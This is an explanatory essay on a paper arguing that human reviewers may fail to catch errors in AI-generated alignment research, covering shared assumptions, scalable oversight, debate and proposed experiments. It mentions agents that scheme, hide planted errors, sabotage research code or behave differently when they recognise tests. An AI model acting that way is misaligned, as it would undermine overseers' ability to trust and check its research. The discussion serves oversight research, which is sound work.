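Bowkis and colleagues expect some benefit from choosing and training judges carefully. Better interfaces could make agents point out the decisions their conclusions depend on. Reviewers could also use structured discussion, such as the Delphi method, in which experts give their opinions separately and revise them after seeing a summary of the others' answers. But they conclude that these measures will probably not be enough, because human judgement has limits. This forecast is based on argument, and it doesn't establish how much a particular training course or interface would help.

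Reviewers with too much AI research to read may hurry and miss more mistakes, a concern for which Bowkis and colleagues cite 2012 work by Goddard and colleagues. People can also rely too heavily on automated advice, which is known as automation bias. This might help explain why the AI-assisted teams in Brodeur and colleagues' trial did worse than the teams without AI, but the weaknesses of the older AI tools they used could also explain it.

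The paper's alternative is to train agents to do the hard-to-supervise tasks reliably. One approach is to train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For instance, an agent that learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests might then be good at designing new ones. But a developer that can't tell a good test from a bad one can't check whether this worked.

Irving told 80,000 Hours that around 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow model had learned to answer factual questions without making racist remarks, but readily wrote racist poems after the team trained it to write poetry as well. Newer models may generalise better, but Irving thinks developers rely too much on good behaviour carrying over to new tasks.

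The other approach is scalable oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Many versions break a difficult question into easier parts, but some parts may still be fuzzy, such as how much people can learn about a large model from an experiment on a small one. Bowkis and colleagues add that existing methods have no satisfactory way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are connected. Debate between AI systems currently has a more basic problem. In the 2026 interview, Irving said models' accuracy broke down after a few turns.

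Irving and Pfau have since helped to found Resolution, a nonprofit that plans to screen AI-generated research with both theory and experiments. A mistaken idea might pass one kind of check and fail the other. The worked example shows how much this could help, since dividing ten papers between two unrelated assumptions reduces the risk from 2.5% to 0.4%. The founders expect their proofs to concern simplified systems, so experiments would still have something to test even after a formal proof. They are not confident that automated alignment research will succeed in time, even if the agents aren't scheming.

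### Objections and replies

Human researchers make many of the same mistakes. They want approval, share assumptions and misjudge what their results imply. Bowkis and colleagues accept this, and expect safety assessments to contain undetected errors whether people or AI write them. They argue only that AI errors are likely to be harder to find. Their reasons are plausible, but they do not estimate how much harder. If the difference is small, their argument is a reason to distrust all safety assessments of powerful AI, including those people write without AI.

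Science has also made progress even when individual scientists judged poorly. For example, physicists eventually abandoned the aether after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. But according to the paper, scientists could keep testing the idea until they got it right. With a sufficiently dangerous AI system, the first mistaken release could be catastrophic.

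This answer is strongest for systems that could do irreversible harm. Developers can often correct a current model's misbehaviour after release, and the paper acknowledges that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, so alignment researchers can learn from some of their mistakes, as physicists did. But those lessons may not apply to a model that is much better at planning or at recognising tests.

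A third objection is that much useful alignment work is easy to check. Anthropic reports that, on the ten failures it chose, its agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original models and perfect performance. This fits Carlsmith's optimism about empirical alignment research.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that tasks that look clear-cut often require judgement calls. An agent that searches for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to construct a scenario and how to interpret the transcript. People could confirm that a new method improves a model's scores on deception tests and still not know how much it lowers the chance of scheming.

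Other industries will also want AI systems whose work people can evaluate, so companies have a commercial reason to work on the problem. Carlsmith cautions that mistakes in those industries might matter less, and that progress there might come too late to help with alignment.

One published response to the paper is that people will give AI research less weight. A developer might have millions of AI papers that look as good as human work, but change its mind only as much as it would after reading thousands of human papers. The main problem would then be wasted effort rather than false confidence. This is a fair correction to the idea that developers will believe whatever an agent writes.

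However, discounting every paper by the same amount doesn't correct for shared assumptions. In the example, ten papers that share one assumption are worth slightly less than four independent papers, and so are a hundred. A developer that counted each AI paper as 0.4 of an independent one would be about right with ten papers. With a hundred, it would act as if it had 40 independent papers and conclude that there was almost no risk.

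Another response is to borrow a method from engineers who verify physical systems. They list the situations that matter and measure how many their tests have covered. Applied to AI, this would replace part of a vague judgement with a number, and a search for missing situations might have revealed some of the behaviours behind the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident. The method would help less in deciding whether a test measures the right property, especially if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. The developer would also still need a way to combine connected results.

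### How to test the argument

To measure how well people judge hard-to-supervise tasks, experimenters need tasks whose answers they already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest questions that specialists can judge but other people can't. Non-specialists would try different review methods, and experimenters would compare their judgments with the specialists' to see which methods worked. Experimenters could also use research that people finished after a model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned the results. They could then vary how people and agents divide the work and see which teams reach the correct conclusions most often.

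The most direct test would be to plant errors in a set of research papers. One team would instruct an agent to hide the errors, and another team would look for them with the help of agents. The experimenters would record which errors survived each method of review and how serious those errors were.

Parts of this test already exist. Studies have planted errors in individual papers to test AI reviewers, and in 2026 Eric Gan and colleagues introduced Auditing Sabotage Bench, a benchmark for detecting and fixing sabotage in machine-learning research code. Chen and colleagues suggest that automated researchers could use it to develop better ways of monitoring AI agents. But reviewing one paper or codebase at a time doesn't test whether people notice a flaw that runs through many. To test that, experimenters could base ten papers on one faulty dataset, describe it differently in each, and count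 how many reviewers realised the results were connected.

Planted errors have two drawbacks as a test of this argument. An agent told to hide a mistake may leave different clues from one that makes the mistake by accident. The experimenters also have to know the correct answer, so they can't plant an error that no person can recognise. A good result would show that reviewers can find difficult errors, but there could still be some they can't find.

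A separate test could measure whether agents can combine connected evidence by asking them to forecast groups of related events and comparing the forecasts with what happened. Suppose a party has a 50% chance of winning each of two neighbouring districts. Its chance of winning both is 25% if the results are independent, but close to 50% if a national swing decides both. An agent that usually treated such connected results as independent would probably also be overconfident about ten papers that share an assumption.

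The paper also proposes giving agents the notes, code and meeting records from a completed research project and comparing how well agents and people continue it. Epoch AI ran a similar test of whether agents could match a machine-learning discovery they hadn't seen. That test measured the ability to do research, which is a different skill from judging whether a finished result is right.

Finally, Bowkis and colleagues suggest condensing large bodies of research. An agent would periodically produce a few new studies meant to capture the findings of hundreds of earlier papers. To score them, a separate agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the originals. Reviewers would have much less to read and fewer connections between papers to understand.

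A high score would show that the condensed studies represented the originals accurately, but the originals could still be wrong. If ten papers assumed that a model couldn't recognise their tests, one new study with the same assumption might predict their conclusions perfectly. Reviewers would still have to question the assumption, although they would have more time to do it.
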